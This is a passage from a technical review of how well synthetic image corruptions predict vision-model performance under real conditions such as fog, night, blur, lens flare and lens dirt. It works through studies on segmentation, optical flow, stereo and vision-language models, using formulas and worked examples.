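| Synthetic test | Real photographs | Correlation | Approximate range |
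|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models are close relatives. Six of them are different sizes of one design, SegFormer.

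The overall correlation of 0.759 is fairly strong. A straight-line prediction from the synthetic average would account for 58% of the variation in the real scores (0.759 squared). Each model's worst score over the 15 corruptions tracked the real scores slightly better than its average did. Other ways of scoring the labels gave similar correlations, between 0.69 and 0.86.

A synthetic corruption can be useful without looking realistic. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people, but it had the highest correlation in the table.

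Fog did much worse, perhaps because ImageNet-C's fog takes no account of distance. Real fog hides a far car more than a near one. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for motion and depth estimation, use a more faithful formula:

y = x · t + l · (1 − t), where t = 20^(−D/V)

Here x is the clean pixel, l is the brightness of the sky, D is the distance to the object and V is the visibility range. An object at a tenth of the visibility range keeps 74% of its original signal, one at half the range keeps 22%, and one at the full range keeps 5%. A uniform layer over the whole picture would make near objects too faint or distant ones too clear.

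That explanation doesn't account for the frost result. Frost doesn't vary with distance either, but its correlation with real fog was almost twice that of synthetic fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a half-transparent layer of ice may affect the models much as fog does. The result could also be partly luck, since fifteen corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairs, and some will match well by chance. The ranges for fog and frost also overlap widely, so it would be premature to use frost as a stand-in for fog.

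The night result is unsurprisingly the weakest, because the brightness corruption only makes images brighter. It is more accurate to say that the benchmark has no night test than to conclude, as Agnihotri and colleagues do, that the corruption models night poorly. The object detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes corruptions for low light and sensor noise, but no real photographs to compare them with. It remains unknown how well realistic synthetic night images would predict performance on real night streets.

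### A correct ranking with wrong scores

Even a perfect correlation would leave a robot developer without the number that matters most. The formula shows why:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are model i's synthetic and real scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. Subtracting 40 points from every real score also lowers ȳ by 40, so the differences yᵢ − ȳ don't change and r stays the same. Halving every real score doesn't change r either.

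The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | mIoU, synthetic corruptions | mIoU, real night | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The synthetic test ranks the models correctly, since A scores higher than B on both the synthetic images and the real night photographs. But both models do much worse on the real photographs than their synthetic scores would predict. If a delivery robot needed a score of at least 50% to avoid obstacles, both models would pass the synthetic test but fall short at night. Adding a third model that scored 50% on the synthetic test and 5% at night would give a correlation of exactly 1, because all three models would lie on a straight line.

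Agnihotri and colleagues limit part of their conclusion to relative comparisons, but they also write that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture images of changed conditions, which doesn't follow from a correlation. A developer could estimate real scores from synthetic ones by fitting a line to the results of several models, but that requires real photographs, and the fit might not hold for a different camera or city. The synthetic test is more useful for narrowing a long list of models to a few worth testing outdoors.

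### Good models tend to be good at everything

Results on two tests can also correlate because some models are better overall. A newer model with more capacity may label clean, corrupted and real night images more accurately, even if the corruptions have nothing in common with night. In that case, the score on clean Cityscapes images might predict the real results just as well, and testing on corrupted images would add no information.

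A gap between two groups of models can produce a high overall correlation between synthetic and real-photograph scores, even if the synthetic test ranks models poorly within each group. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* provides some evidence of such a gap. Segmentation models with transformer backbones, a newer design, coped clearly better with corruptions than those with older convolutional backbones. Models that scored better on clean images also tended to have better worst-case scores under corruption.

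Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, devised a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. They first worked out how accurate an ordinary model with a given score on the standard test would be on a harder one, β. A model's effective robustness ρ is what it achieves beyond that:

ρ = accuracy on the harder test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

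Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions, including 38 image corruptions and several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set accounted for nearly all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of that test set, and for 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Most training methods meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs, meaning no accuracy beyond what the standard score predicts. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but the gains on newly collected test sets such as ImageNetV2 were small. The highest effective robustness they cite on those sets, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, was 2.1 percentage points.

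Effective robustness, like the relative scores for ImageNet-C, can improve even when a method lowers accuracy everywhere. Classifiers trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that counted the worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the training.

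The same correction would help with the street scenes. The partial correlation estimates how closely synthetic and real scores agree among models with equal clean scores:

r(s, a | c) = [r(s, a) − r(s, c) · r(a, c)] / √[(1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(a, c)²)]

Here s is the synthetic score, a the ACDC score and c the clean score. Agnihotri and colleagues report r(s, a), which is 0.759, but not r(s, c) or r(a, c). As an invented example, if the clean score correlated at 0.9 with the synthetic score and at 0.8 with the ACDC score, the partial correlation would be only 0.15. If both were 0.7, it would be 0.53. The published figure is therefore compatible with the corruptions adding a lot of information beyond the clean score or almost none.

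General model quality probably doesn't fully explain the correlation between synthetic and real scores. If it did, the individual corruptions should all have predicted the real scores about equally well, but their correlations ranged from 0.270 to 0.867. Brightening is also one of the milder corruptions, so a model's score on brightened images should be close to its clean score. Scores on brightened images correlated only weakly with night scores, which suggests that clean scores also predict night scores poorly. Publishing the correlation between clean scores and ACDC scores would settle the question without new experiments.

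### Real blur

Taori and colleagues' natural tests mostly changed what was in the pictures or how they were collected, so the results may be weaker evidence against corruption benchmarks than they seem. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a chair on its side is difficult for a different reason than a blurred photograph of an upright one.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested blur directly in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They report that results on synthetic blur tracked results on these photographs, contrary to what Taori and colleagues had suggested. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that larger models, added attention layers, varied alterations of the training images and pretraining on more data all helped on both ImageNet-C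 and these photographs. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix again gave the lowest error.

This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because it shows that specific changes to a model improved both scores. It doesn't show that the two scores improved by the same amount. The sample is also small, at 1,000 photographs, so a measured error rate near 50% has a margin of about three points either way. People usually upload a blurry photograph because it still shows something, so the worst frames from a shaking robot are probably missing.

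*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* concludes from the blur test that ImageNet-C can track performance on real-world corruptions in general. The evidence covers only blur, so it can't support a claim about noise, fog or darkness.

In other tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. When they tested the models on shops in France, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the methods of altering training images helped much. Using photographs from an older camera system changed error rates little. For a robot that moves to a new country, unfamiliar buildings may therefore be a bigger problem than a different camera, but corruption benchmarks test only the effects of the camera.

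### Real light under laboratory control

Photographs from the street or the internet differ in many ways at once. A night photograph in ACDC doesn't show quite the same scene as a daytime photograph in Cityscapes, so some of the drop in a model's score may come from the scene rather than the darkness. Baek and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset ImageNet-ES by photographing the same pictures on a screen while changing only the light and the camera.

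The test set uses 1,000 pictures, five from each of 200 classes. The researchers photographed each picture 32 times with the room lights on and 32 times with them off. Each set of 32 had 27 shots with manual settings, covering every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and five with automatic exposure. The total is 64,000 photographs (1,000 × 2 × 32).

The settings cover a much wider range than most synthetic corruptions. Shutter speeds run from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, a factor of 250, and apertures from f/5 to f/16, which changes the light by a factor of about 10. Together, they give the sensor about 2,560 times as much light at one extreme as at the other. The ISO setting then amplifies the signal by up to another 64 times. A good automatic exposure system would not choose many of these combinations. An average over all of them is useful for finding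 weaknesses, but the automatic shots are closer to what most robots would record.

The results on ImageNet-ES were less encouraging than those on the street scenes or the blurry photographs. Training methods that raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C slightly lowered it on the real captures. This doesn't contradict Agnihotri and colleagues, who compared different models with broadly similar training data, while Baek and colleagues compared different ways of training one model. A synthetic score can be a reasonable guide for choosing among existing models even if it is a poor target for improving one, as Mintun and colleagues' tests with new corruptions also suggest.

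### Motion and depth

A moving robot also has to estimate how fast things are moving and how far away they are. Oei and colleagues built RobustSpring to test models on three such tasks: optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel between two video frames; stereo estimation, which uses two cameras side by side to measure distance; and scene flow, which combines motion and distance in three dimensions. They applied 20 corruptions to rendered video and tested 17 models. Where it made sense, they kept the corruptions consistent over time and between the two cameras, so that a snowflake, for example, follows a path through the scene.

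Their score measures stability rather than accuracy. For optical flow it is the average distance, in pixels, between the model's estimates on clean and corrupted video:

R = (1/|Ω|) · Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(clean) − fᵢ(corrupted)‖

The sum runs over all pixels i in the image Ω, and lower scores are better. A model that always predicted no motion would get a perfect score of zero, so Oei and colleagues also publish accuracy.

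Rain and snow affected optical flow estimates the most, while changes in colour had little effect. For SEA-RAFT, the model with the best average, brightening shifted the estimates by 0.21 pixels and rain by 16.73. Most of the rain's effect came from the models spreading the motion of the drops onto the background. When the researchers left out every pixel that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image, the rain score changed by at most 5%. A robot could therefore misjudge the movement of a wall behind the rain.

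Noise was particularly damaging for stereo models, which estimate disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the left and right images. Distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the disparity. Disparity estimates from one version of LEAStereo changed by an average of 1.27 pixels under brightening and 80.89 pixels under Gaussian noise. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels. Overestimating that disparity by 80 pixels would place the object less than 4 metres away, and a robot might brake unnecessarily.

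The rankings also depended on how the researchers combined scores across corruptions. Rain and snow affected FlowNet2 so badly that it ranked eighth of nine optical flow models by average score, but it ranked third by median. The median may be the better guide for a robot that works indoors.

Oei and colleagues also checked their results on KITTI, a set of real videos recorded from a car. They estimated the noise in each frame and took the noisiest 10%. These frames have no clean versions, so they compared each model's accuracy on the noisy frames with its accuracy on the rest. Models that were relatively stable under synthetic noise also tended to be relatively stable on the noisy frames. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected from its synthetic score, possibly because its training data included KITTI.

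The abstract presents this as evidence that RobustSpring results indicate real-world robustness. That claim is too broad, because the check covers only optical flow and noise, and the researchers describe a qualitative match without reporting a correlation. The noisy frames may also have been harder for other reasons, since a program that estimates noise from a single image can mistake fine texture, such as leaves, for noise.

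Synthetic corruptions remain a problem even when they are applied to real video. Yi and colleagues degraded KITTI recordings for their optical flow benchmark, and they state that their simulated effects are not equivalent to recorded bad conditions. Neither their benchmark nor RobustSpring compares its synthetic rain and snow with recordings of real storms, although those two corruptions disturbed the optical flow estimates most in RobustSpring.

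## Lens flare, dirt and other objects on the lens

ImageNet-C does not include lens flare. The most careful simulations of flare come from research on training models to remove it from photographs. Two datasets made for this purpose, Flare7K and FlareX, follow the optics fairly closely. Robustness tests often use something much cruder, such as a bright blob added to the image. Simulations of dirt are similarly crude when they use sharp black spots, because real dirt on a lens rarely looks like that.

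### Scattered light and ghosts

*Flare7K* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes types of flare by how they behave when the light source moves. Scattering flare surrounds the light and moves with it. It occurs because dust, scratches and grease on the lens send some of the light off its intended path, and it has three components:

- **Glare** is a smooth glow around the light.
- **Shimmer** is a pattern of short rays, which come from the edges of the aperture and from thin defects in the lens.
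- **Streaks** are much longer and brighter lines. They appear when oil or fine scratches on the front of the lens all run in the same direction, for example after someone has wiped it.

Daytime scenes are usually bright enough to hide lens flare, but at night even a weak lamp can cause a streak across the whole image.

The shape of scattering flare barely depends on where the light is in the frame. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Real Flare Removal*, explain that in a typical consumer camera, light from every direction passes through the same part of the front surface and meets the same dirt. The flare is the Fourier transform F of the pattern f(x) that the dirty surface imposes on the light. Light that arrives at an angle θ only shifts the result:

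F[f(x) · exp(i2πu₀x)] = F(u − u₀), where u₀ = sin θ / λ

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. Two street lamps in one picture should therefore have streaks in the same direction. A program that chooses a random streak for each lamp gets this wrong.

Reflective flare, also known as ghosting, occurs when light reflects off two glass surfaces inside the lens and heads towards the sensor again. It forms a ghost, often a circle or polygon. A lens with n surfaces has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that can produce a ghost, so ten surfaces can produce 45. Most are too faint to see. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light, so two reflections leave about 0.16%, and anti-reflective coatings reduce this further. But the sun is so much brighter than a road that even a tiny fraction of its light can be visible.

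Ghosts usually lie on the straight line through the light source and the centre of the image. A simple model of a ghost's position g is:

g = c − k · (s − c)

Here c is the centre of the image, s is the position of the light, and k depends on which surfaces reflected it. If the light is 300 pixels to the right of the centre and k is 0.5, the ghost is 150 pixels to the left. If the camera then turns until the light is 200 pixels to the right, the light has moved 100 pixels to the left and the ghost 50 pixels to the right. A tracking program could easily mistake the ghost for a moving object, a risk Dai and colleagues mention for programs that track aircraft.

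### How Flare7K and FlareX produce flare

To make *Flare7K*, the researchers took hundreds of night photographs and sorted the scattering flares into 25 types. They recreated each type in Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program. For glare, they measured how its colour changed with distance from the lamp and applied that curve to a round gradient. They drew the streaks by hand, because one side of a real streak is often much sharper than the other. For ghosts, they filmed short videos, picked the most similar shapes from a library of 51, and arranged them in a line with the light. The dataset has 200 variations of each type, for a total of 5,000 scattering flares and 2,000 reflective ones.

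Some flare effects near the lamp were too complicated to simulate. In *Flare7K++*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore added 962 real flares to the simulated ones. They put water, oil, alcohol or fizzy drinks on the rear camera lenses of three phones, wiped them with fingers or cloth, and photographed a lamp in a dark room. They trained a flare-removal network with and without the real flares and tested it on real photographs. Adding the real flares raised its score from 27.3 to 27.6 decibels over the whole picture and from 21.3 to 22.6 in the streaks. The simulated flares were apparently good enough for most of the picture but not for the streaks.

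Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FlareX*, used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to make 9,500 flares of 95 types. Earlier datasets gave flares a random size and brightness. FlareX adjusts the brightness with a law of illumination:

E = I · cos θ / d²

E is the light that reaches the lens, I is the strength of the lamp, d is its distance and θ is its angle from the direction the camera points. A lamp 5 metres away therefore produces 16 times as much light at the lens as the same lamp at 20 metres. A separate program estimates the distances from a single photograph, so they are sometimes wrong. The adjustment also uses distance and angle but not I, so it is the same for a floodlight and a bicycle lamp at the same distance and angle.

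Qu and colleagues also built 60 virtual scenes so that they would not have to estimate distances. They moved a camera through each scene and rendered every view with and without flare, which gave 3,000 image pairs. These pairs come closer than the rest of this material to what a moving robot's camera would record, because the flare changes with the camera's position.

The law of illumination improved flare removal only slightly, from 25.1 to 25.5 decibels for one network. Training that network on FlareX instead of Flare7K++ made more difference, raising the score from 23.6 to 25.5. That comparison used test photographs that Qu and colleagues collected themselves, but they had good reason to replace the old ones. Dai and colleagues had taken each flare-free photograph after cleaning the lens, which doesn't remove ghosts. Qu and colleagues instead blocked the lamp with a small eye-exam paddle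 and left the covered area out of the score. On the older test photographs, people preferred results from training on Flare7K++ to results from training on Flare7K in 96% of cases, but the decibel score matched that preference in only 67%. On the new photographs, the figures were 95% and 93%.

### Adding light to a finished picture

In the sensor, light from the flare simply adds to light from the scene. The values in a finished picture don't add in the same way, because the camera has already brightened the dark tones. This step is called gamma encoding:

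v = L^(1/γ)

L is the amount of light and v is the stored value, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is usually about 2.2. To add a flare correctly, a program has to convert both pictures back to light, add them, and encode the sum again:

v = (v_scene^γ + v_flare^γ)^(1/γ)

Dai and colleagues do this with a random γ between 1.8 and 2.2.

The common shortcut in robustness tests skips the conversion. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, add a round blob directly to the finished pixels:

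I' = clip(I + α · 255 · exp(−d² / 2r²))

I is the original pixel value, from 0 to 255, and d is its distance from the centre of the blob. The radius r is chosen at random between 150 and 300 pixels, and the strength α between 1.0 and 1.5. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 255.

Take a pixel with a value of 80, at a distance of 300 pixels from a blob with r = 200 and α = 1.2. The exponential is exp(−90,000 / 80,000), or 0.325, so the blob adds 0.325 × 1.2 × 255, or about 99. The new value is 179. A darker neighbour with a value of 40 becomes 139. Adding the same flare as light, with γ at 2.2, gives a different result:

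| | Darker pixel | Brighter pixel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Blob added to finished pixels | 139 | 179 | 40 |
| Same flare added as light | 105 | 124 | 19 |

The shortcut makes both pixels too bright but keeps the full difference between them, whereas the correct version halves it. Vision systems rely on such differences to find the edges of objects, so the blob can be too easy a test away from its centre, even though it looks dramatic. Within about 121 pixels of the centre (200 × √(2 ln 1.2)), even a black pixel turns completely white, so no image detail survives there.

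The blob also has no streaks or ghosts. Its effect fades quickly, adding only about 3 levels 600 pixels away, whereas a strong real flare can lower contrast across the whole frame. Because the formula sets the radius in pixels, the same blob covers a larger share of a small image than of a large one. Its position is random, not tied to a lamp or the sun. In a video, the blob would not move as real flare does, because it would jump around if placed separately in each frame and stay still as the camera turned if its position were fixed.

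Converting pixel values to light intensities doesn't solve every problem either. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out that cameras compress very bright tones in a way that a program can't reverse from the finished picture. Cameras also shorten their exposure when a strong light is in view. In 100 pictures that Zhou and colleagues took with an iPhone, the average exposure was 0.985 milliseconds without a strong light in view and 0.075 milliseconds with one, about 13 times shorter. If nothing else changed, this would lower a pixel value of 100 to about 31. A real flare can therefore come with a darker scene around it, while adding a flare to an existing photograph can only make it brighter.

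Zhou and colleagues blend the scene and flare images instead of adding them, giving the scene less weight at pixels where the flare is brighter. This prevents the whole picture from becoming brighter, although it isn't an exact model of a camera.

### Drawn dirt and real dirt

ImageNet-C's spatter starts from random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich's code works as follows:

1. Fill a grid the size of the image with random numbers. At severity 1 their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation 0.3.
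2. Blur the grid so that neighbouring numbers merge into soft patches. At severity 1 the blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels.
3. Set every number below a cut-off to zero, which leaves separate islands. The cut-off at severity 1 is 0.69.
4. At severities 1 to 3, treat the islands as water. Shade them according to the distance from their edges, so that they look raised, and add a pale turquoise colour to the image.
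5. At severities 4 and 5, treat the islands as mud. Soften their edges slightly and blend in dark brown as a partly opaque layer.

The blur at severity 1 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.02, so only around 3% of the pixels pass the cut-off. Between severities 3 and 4, the material changes from water to mud, and the amount changes too. The water only adds light, and doesn't bend or blur the scene behind it as a real drop would. The mud hides what is behind it. A sudden fall in accuracy at severity 4 could therefore mean that a model works with water but not with mud, rather than that it has reached a general limit.

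Real dirt differs from dirt drawn onto an image mainly because it is so close to the camera. A camera focused on the road can't also focus on a speck a few millimetres away, so the speck has no sharp outline. The speck may also block only part of the light. Suppose the light for one pixel passes through a patch of the front glass 2 millimetres wide. An opaque speck 0.5 millimetres wide blocks about 6% of that light ((0.5 / 2)²) and appears as a faint smudge. A lump of mud wider than 2 millimetres can hide that part of the scene completely.

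The effect of dirt also depends on the type of camera. In consumer cameras, as Jin and colleagues describe them, light from all directions passes through the same patch of glass, so a speck slightly dims the whole picture and causes flare rather than making a visible spot. Many wide-angle cameras have a large front glass, and light from different directions crosses different parts of it, so dirt hides particular regions of the view.

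A black disc, a common imitation of an object on the lens, is a reasonable model of a thumb or a thick lump of mud, except that its edge is too sharp. It exaggerates the effect of a small speck and leaves out the light that dirt scatters in sunshine. Drawn cracks understate the effect of real ones. They are thin, sharp lines that hide very few pixels, while a real crack would be out of focus and could spread streaks across the picture whenever the camera faced a lamp.

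Mammen and colleagues use a milder blockage, placing two to four ellipses on the image and filling them with a heavily blurred copy of the scene. This is closer to a water drop or a greasy fingerprint, because some light and colour still get through. But the ellipses have hard edges and don't darken the image or cause flare.

Because real dirt stays in place, a test that draws new random spatter for every frame is too easy. An object hidden in one frame will probably be visible in the next, so a robot can wait, whereas with real mud it may have to turn its camera. Flare7K doesn't include dirt that stays in place either, because Dai and colleagues left out "lens orbs", which are out-of-focus dust or drops that light up near a lamp and stay fixed in the frame. They left out the orbs because video makes them easier to remove. NavTrust, a navigation benchmark covered later, tests simulated robots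 with both flare and foreign objects.

Researchers in the car industry have collected images of real dirt on lenses. Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) released *WoodScape*, a dataset of more than 10,000 images from four fisheye cameras mounted around a car. It has labels for 40 classes, and soiling detection is one of its nine tasks. In *SoilingNet* (2019), Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues trained a network to detect soiling on such cameras and distinguish opaque dirt from transparent dirt. Soiled images are hard to collect because lenses rarely get badly dirty. In *Let's Get Dirty* (2021), Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues trained a network to generate new patterns of dirt, and report that adding these to the training images improved soiling detection by 18%. That figure doesn't measure how many pedestrians or kerbs a car misses because of dirt.

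### How flare affects detection

Studies of flare removal mostly support their claims about detection with example pictures. *FlareX* includes photographs in which a detector misses bicycles and motorcycles until a program removes the flare. In an example from *Flare7K++*, a segmentation model labels a pole as road and plants as sky. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) has only one figure on segmentation and depth. A few chosen examples can show that flare causes these errors, but not how often.

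In the most direct quantitative study, *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car for 30 seconds. The parked car's police-style flashing lights were off for the first half of the video and on for the second. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and a driving system normally ignores objects that score below some threshold. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but fluctuated once they were on, and for three of the detectors it fell below 0.4 in some frames. In one pair of frames, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

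Feldman and colleagues found similar fluctuations with other driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark. Using a tracking program to link detections from frame to frame did not solve the problem. The lights keep flashing as a car approaches, so the errors can recur just when the car needs to brake. But the researchers tested public detectors rather than Tesla's own, and they warn that their findings may not explain actual crashes. The flashes also changed the brightness of the parked car, so lens flare may not account for the whole effect.

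*GLARE* (2022) covers sunlight with 2,157 images of American traffic signs from 33 dashcam videos. Detectors trained on ordinary images averaged 19.4 out of 100 on mean average precision (mAP), which measures how accurately a detector finds and outlines objects. Training on images with sun glare raised the average to 39.6, and training on a mixture of conditions worked best. The low first score can't be attributed to glare alone, because the test had no matching glare-free images of the same signs. Some of the gain may also have come from training on similar roads and cameras. Still, the results are good evidence that training on ordinary images leaves detectors poorly prepared for low sun.

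*CAM-FRN* (2023) measures segmentation instead. It adds synthetic flare to two sets of street scenes and trains a network to remove it. After removal, a segmentation model had an mIoU of 71.3% on one set and 60.3% on the other, which the paper reports as better than with earlier removal methods. The same kind of program generated the flare in the training and test images, so performance on a real windscreen could be worse.

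### Removing flare and cleaning the lens

Flare removal works well when judged by image quality. On the real test photographs in *Flare7K++*, the best network raised the score from 22.6 to 27.6 decibels, so the typical error per pixel fell from roughly 19 levels out of 255 to 11. In the streaks, the error fell from about 56 levels to 19. But the method can mistake distant windows and street lamps for ghosts and erase them, which would be a serious fault in a car that has to see traffic lights. It also can't recover detail where the flare has turned the picture completely white.

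The lamp or sun may also be just outside the frame, leaving only the flare visible. *LightsOut* (2025) first generates a plausible extension of the image that includes the light, then removes the flare. The method still works less well when the whole image is bright or the flare covers much of it. A robot driving towards a low sun would often face both conditions.

Feldman and colleagues tested four flare-removal methods and found that they improved image quality but did not significantly improve detection. The methods were also too slow for the Tesla camera, which records 36 frames per second and so leaves about 28 milliseconds to process each frame, including detection.

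Their own remedy, Caracetamol, keeps the original detector running on the original frame while a faster program removes the flare and passes the result to a second detector, trained on images of emergency lights. It then combines both sets of detections, so the first detector can still find an object that flare removal erases by mistake. For two of the three detectors they tried, average confidence rose by 0.20 and its lower bound by 0.33, while the system processed 30 to 50 frames per second. They tested it on YouTube videos, not in a moving car that had to act on the detections.

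A moving camera can also help remove ghosts, because a ghost shifts against the scene behind it. Jin and colleagues combine several views into a 3D reconstruction and use it to produce an image without ghosts. This method doesn't help with dirt that covers the same region in every view.

Dirt usually needs a physical remedy. A soiling detector can switch on a washer or an air jet, or signal the driving system to ignore one part of the image until the lens is clean. This is safer than using software to fill in the hidden region, because the software could generate an empty road where someone is standing. Cleaning also reduces scattering flare, which comes largely from the dirt, but it doesn't remove ghosts. The survey *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) covers both hardware and software remedies. Hardware matters most for ghosts. A lens hood blocks light from outside the frame, and coatings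 weaken reflections between the glass surfaces. But coatings work best for particular colours and angles of light, so even a clean, expensive lens can produce ghosts when it faces the sun.

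## Vision-language models on degraded images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Robot developers use VLMs because one model can describe a scene, point to a named object and suggest the next step, often without training for the particular task. Mammen and colleagues explain that in conventional driving systems, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan the route, and errors build up as one program passes its results to the next. They add that systems that go straight from camera images to driving actions avoid those handovers but still perform poorly in rare situations, where a VLM's general knowledge could help. Many models that output robot movements are also built on a VLM.

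A VLM's general knowledge makes the effect of a bad image harder to measure. An image classifier can use only the pixels, but a VLM can also guess from the question, for example that a stop sign is red. If its score barely falls when the images get worse, the model may be good at interpreting poor images, or the questions may be answerable without any image.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested VLMs with 49 types of image distortion. Forty-two have three severity levels and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which gives 133 settings (42 × 3 + 7). Many of the distortions come from ImageNet-C, but the set also includes darkening, covered regions, rotation, resizing and watermarks.

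*VLM-RobustBench* tested 11 openly available models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Its main results cover the nine that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first. A later conference version covers 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same main conclusions.

All the questions are multiple choice. The researchers used 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. They also asked every question without the image, which allowed them to calculate how much each model benefits from seeing it. They call this the visual gain (VG), and use it to define a relative corruption error (RCE):

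VG = accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images

RCE = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on corrupted images) / VG

An RCE of 100% means that the corrupted image helps the model no more than having no image. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% without them, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. The worst corruption lowered its accuracy to 60.0%. By the usual measure, it retained 67% of its performance, but the 30.2-point drop erased 63% of its visual gain. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

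The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench for two of the families, in percentage points at low, medium and high severity.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
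| Frosted glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Upsampling, which resizes the image and fills in new pixels by interpolation, was the most damaging corruption for every model on MMBench, lowering scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points at high severity. Cameras don't usually produce upsampling or elastic distortion by themselves, although a robot's software may well resize images before the model receives them. Noise, a more typical camera fault, lowered the InternVL3.5 models' scores by more than twice as much as the Qwen3-VL models' scores.

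Reasoning at length before answering helped Qwen3-VL-8B on clean images but made almost no difference under the worst corruption, severe upsampling. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version scored 50.0% on clean images and the direct version scored 35.2%. Under severe upsampling, they scored 26.9% and 26.3%.

### How bad an image looks

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how distorted an image looks to a person is a weak guide to how much the distortion hurts a model's performance. In their main example, darkening at high severity makes the picture look much worse but lowers scores by only 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted glass blur is hard to notice and lowers them by 8.1. Frosted glass blur also lowers scores more at low severity than at high severity, possibly because the stronger settings smooth away some of the jagged edges that shuffled pixels leave, but the researchers didn't establish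 the cause.

Their explanation for the general pattern is that most VLMs divide an image into small square patches before processing it. Noise, compression and brightness changes leave each part of the scene in place, but glass blur, stretching and resizing disturb the arrangement of pixels within a patch. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

Some of the other examples are less convincing. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at high severity, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. But the researchers kept the questions and correct answers the same. If a question asks which object is at the top, or what colour a car is, changing the picture also changes the correct answer, so a model that correctly describes the altered picture is marked wrong.

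On average, more severe corruption still lowers scores more. At low severity, corruption lowered the MMBench score by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption, and by more than ten points in two. At high severity, those counts were 94 and 38. As in other benchmarks, the severity labels are a poor basis for comparing types of corruption. They also reflect the designers' judgement of how bad the images look, not ratings from a group of people.

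*SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people more directly, because people answered some of the same questions. The researchers reconstructed real rooms in 3D from video and rendered views of them with nine kinds of degradation. They used the 3D reconstructions to determine the correct answers to 1,102 questions, such as how far the camera had moved or which object was longer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows the scores of three, in per cent.

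| Condition | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.4 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| Over-exposure | 55.8 | 49.9 | 63.3 | 45.5 |
| Motion blur | 50.9 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 40.1 |
| Low light | 51.7 | 42.5 | 51.2 | 36.1 |
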